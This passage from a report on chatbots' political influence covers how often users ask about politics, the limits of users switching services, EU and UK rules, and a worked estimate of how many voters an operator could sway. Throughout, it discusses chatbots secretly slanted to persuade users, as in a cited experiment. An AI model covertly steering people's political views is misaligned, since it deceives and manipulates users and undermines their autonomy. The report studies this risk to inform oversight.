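How often people ask therefore matters, and politics is a small part of chatbot use. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week. About 5.75% touched on politics or social issues, broadly defined, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. If American chatbot users behave like Claude's, Graphite's figure of 5.4 billion sessions a month would imply about 18,000 requests for a voting recommendation a day.

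The share rises as an election gets closer. On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations were about elections or voting, ten times the September figure, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) found a smaller rise of about 20% in states that held primaries in May. Only 3% of the political conversations it studied ended in advice. People mostly wanted an explanation, and chatbots and search had equal effects in that kind of use.

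An important exception is low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, where Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding. Voters know least about these contests and newspapers cover them least, and effects in the ranking experiments were also largest when participants knew nothing about the candidates. Mistakes matter more in these contests too. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported just before the election that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

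### Comparing answers and leaving

The main argument against worrying about operators' influence is that people can switch services. Nearly all ChatGPT users still use Google, several chatbots are free, and rivals are growing. An operator whose answers look slanted could lose customers to its rivals. Search engines also had much of this influence for two decades, and in most countries one company had nearly all of it. When a question moves from Google to ChatGPT, influence moves from the dominant company to a competitor.

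Some of the evidence supports this. In the hidden-persuasion experiment, participants who used the slanted chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The experiment also showed that people can switch easily. Participants who already used another chatbot brought a summary of their preferences written by that chatbot, and within a month they rated the new one slightly higher than at the start.

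Chatbots also persuade less when people believe the chatbots are politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short, general warning before the conversation helped protect people from being persuaded.

But these checks work only if people notice, and the slant did the chatbot's operator little harm. Users' willingness to continue fell by about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, and their trust in the platform didn't fall. They also sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers were paying them to hold at least ten conversations a week, so this is little evidence of whether they would have left.

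People can use both Google and ChatGPT without comparing their answers, for example by asking Google for a plumber and ChatGPT about a tax credit. Once they have an answer from one, few people ask the other the same question. Most don't check the sources either. Shi and colleagues found that over ten months, 74% of households that used ChatGPT made no recorded visit to an outside website from it, compared with 10% of those that used Google. In the Reuters Institute's survey, people who clicked through from a chatbot were more likely than search users to say they wanted to verify the news, but they are a small minority.

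Competition has a mixed effect on influence. Chatbots spread answers over more companies than search did, so no operator can easily mislead everyone, but each has more freedom over the answers it gives. In the more common case, Google's own AI settles the question, and Google writes the answer where it used to list other people's pages. This looks like the largest addition to any single company's influence, and the argument from competition applies least to it because the user stays with Google.

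Outsiders can do some of the comparing that users don't. Anyone can ask several chatbots the same question every day and watch for changes, and a company trying to influence many people would have to slant many answers. This monitoring works best for crude changes like Grok's. It works less well if the slant depends on who is asking, because an auditor wouldn't see the answers other users get.

### What the rules require

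On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, on the same day as it designated Reddit and Roblox. The category covers search services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it carries the law's heaviest duties. OpenAI will have to:

- assess every year how ChatGPT could harm elections, public debate, health or fundamental rights, and reduce the risks it finds
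- pay for an independent audit every year
- keep a public archive of its advertisements
- give approved researchers access to data

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules. The duties begin four months after the company receives notice, so for ChatGPT they should start around the end of December 2026.

Google Search has had the same status since 2023, so Google must already consider its AI answers when it assesses the risks of its search engine. In December 2025 the Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode on unfair terms. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Slightly shifting a million people's opinions of basic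 income probably wouldn't meet those conditions.

Britain regulates Google's answers mainly through competition law. In October 2025 its competition regulator gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator impose specific rules on the company. The decision covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini chatbot. The opt-out that Google introduced for websites in August 2026 resulted from this power. Ofcom also treats chatbots that search the web as search services under the Online Safety Act, which covers illegal content and child protection.

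None of these rules requires an operator to be neutral on political questions, and a rule that did would leave a government to decide what neutral means. The European duties may still matter a good deal, because researchers with access to data could find a slant that users miss. But an annual audit would be slow to catch a slant that lasted only for the final two weeks of a campaign.

### A worked example

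We can put rough numbers on the influence of a single operator by multiplying four inputs:

people moved = users × share asking about the matter × effect × share that lasts

This calculation estimates what OpenAI could achieve in the United States by secretly instructing ChatGPT to favour one side of a national policy question. Nobody has shown that OpenAI has done this.

The number of users is the easiest input. If 44% of about 270 million adults use ChatGPT, that makes 119 million.

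The estimated share of chatbot users who ask about politics or elections depends heavily on the survey. Pew's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about the elections. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, that is about 16% of users. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April poll of 1,000 adults, found that 56% never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The other 44% would be about 90% of chatbot users, which seems far too high but can serve as an upper limit.

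The field experiment's average effect of 1 point already includes people who never got the message, so multiplying it by the share who ask would count them twice. About half of the participants got the message because of the secret instructions, so the effect on those people was about 2 points, which is the low value here. The high value is 21 points, from one open conversation. For the share of the effect that lasts, the estimate uses the 36% to 42% that Hackenburg and colleagues measured after a month.

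| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 119 million | 119 million |
| Share of them asking | 16% | 90% |
| Effect on those who ask | 2 points | 21 points |
| Share that lasts a month | 36% | 42% |
| People moved | 140,000 | 9.4 million |

The high figure is close to impossible. It would require nearly every user to ask about politics and then have an openly one-sided conversation, which the press would quickly report. A more realistic case uses the lower share of 16% and the tilted replies about social media, which produced a shift of 0.168 standard deviations, or roughly 5 to 10 points. If the shift is 7 points and 40% of it lasts, the estimate is about 540,000 people, or 0.2% of adults.

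The field experiment offers a rough check. Its average effect of 1 point applies to all users, whether they asked or not, so it gives 119 million × 1% × 36%, or about 430,000. The two results are close, but the 1 point is so uncertain that the agreement may be luck. Both results are also high for a single issue. The surveys count people who ask about any political matter, and if only one in ten of them asks about this issue, the estimate of 540,000 falls to 54,000.

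The same calculation for Google gives a similar result. About 60% of American adults, or 162 million people, read AI summaries in search results, which is more than use ChatGPT. Summaries are short texts, which had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation in the *Science* study. With the other inputs unchanged, Google could persuade about 500,000 people. This assumes that Google would be willing to show summaries on the question, and the effect could be smaller because people may skim summaries that they would read carefully in a paid experiment.

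Small contests differ because the effect doesn't have time to fade. Suppose 100,000 people vote for a county judge, and 8,000 of them ask a chatbot about the candidates with the ballot in front of them. If 7,200 use ChatGPT and its answers shift their choice by 7 points, about 500 people change their vote. Each change moves a vote from one candidate to the other, so the gap between them changes by about 1,000 votes, or one percentage point.
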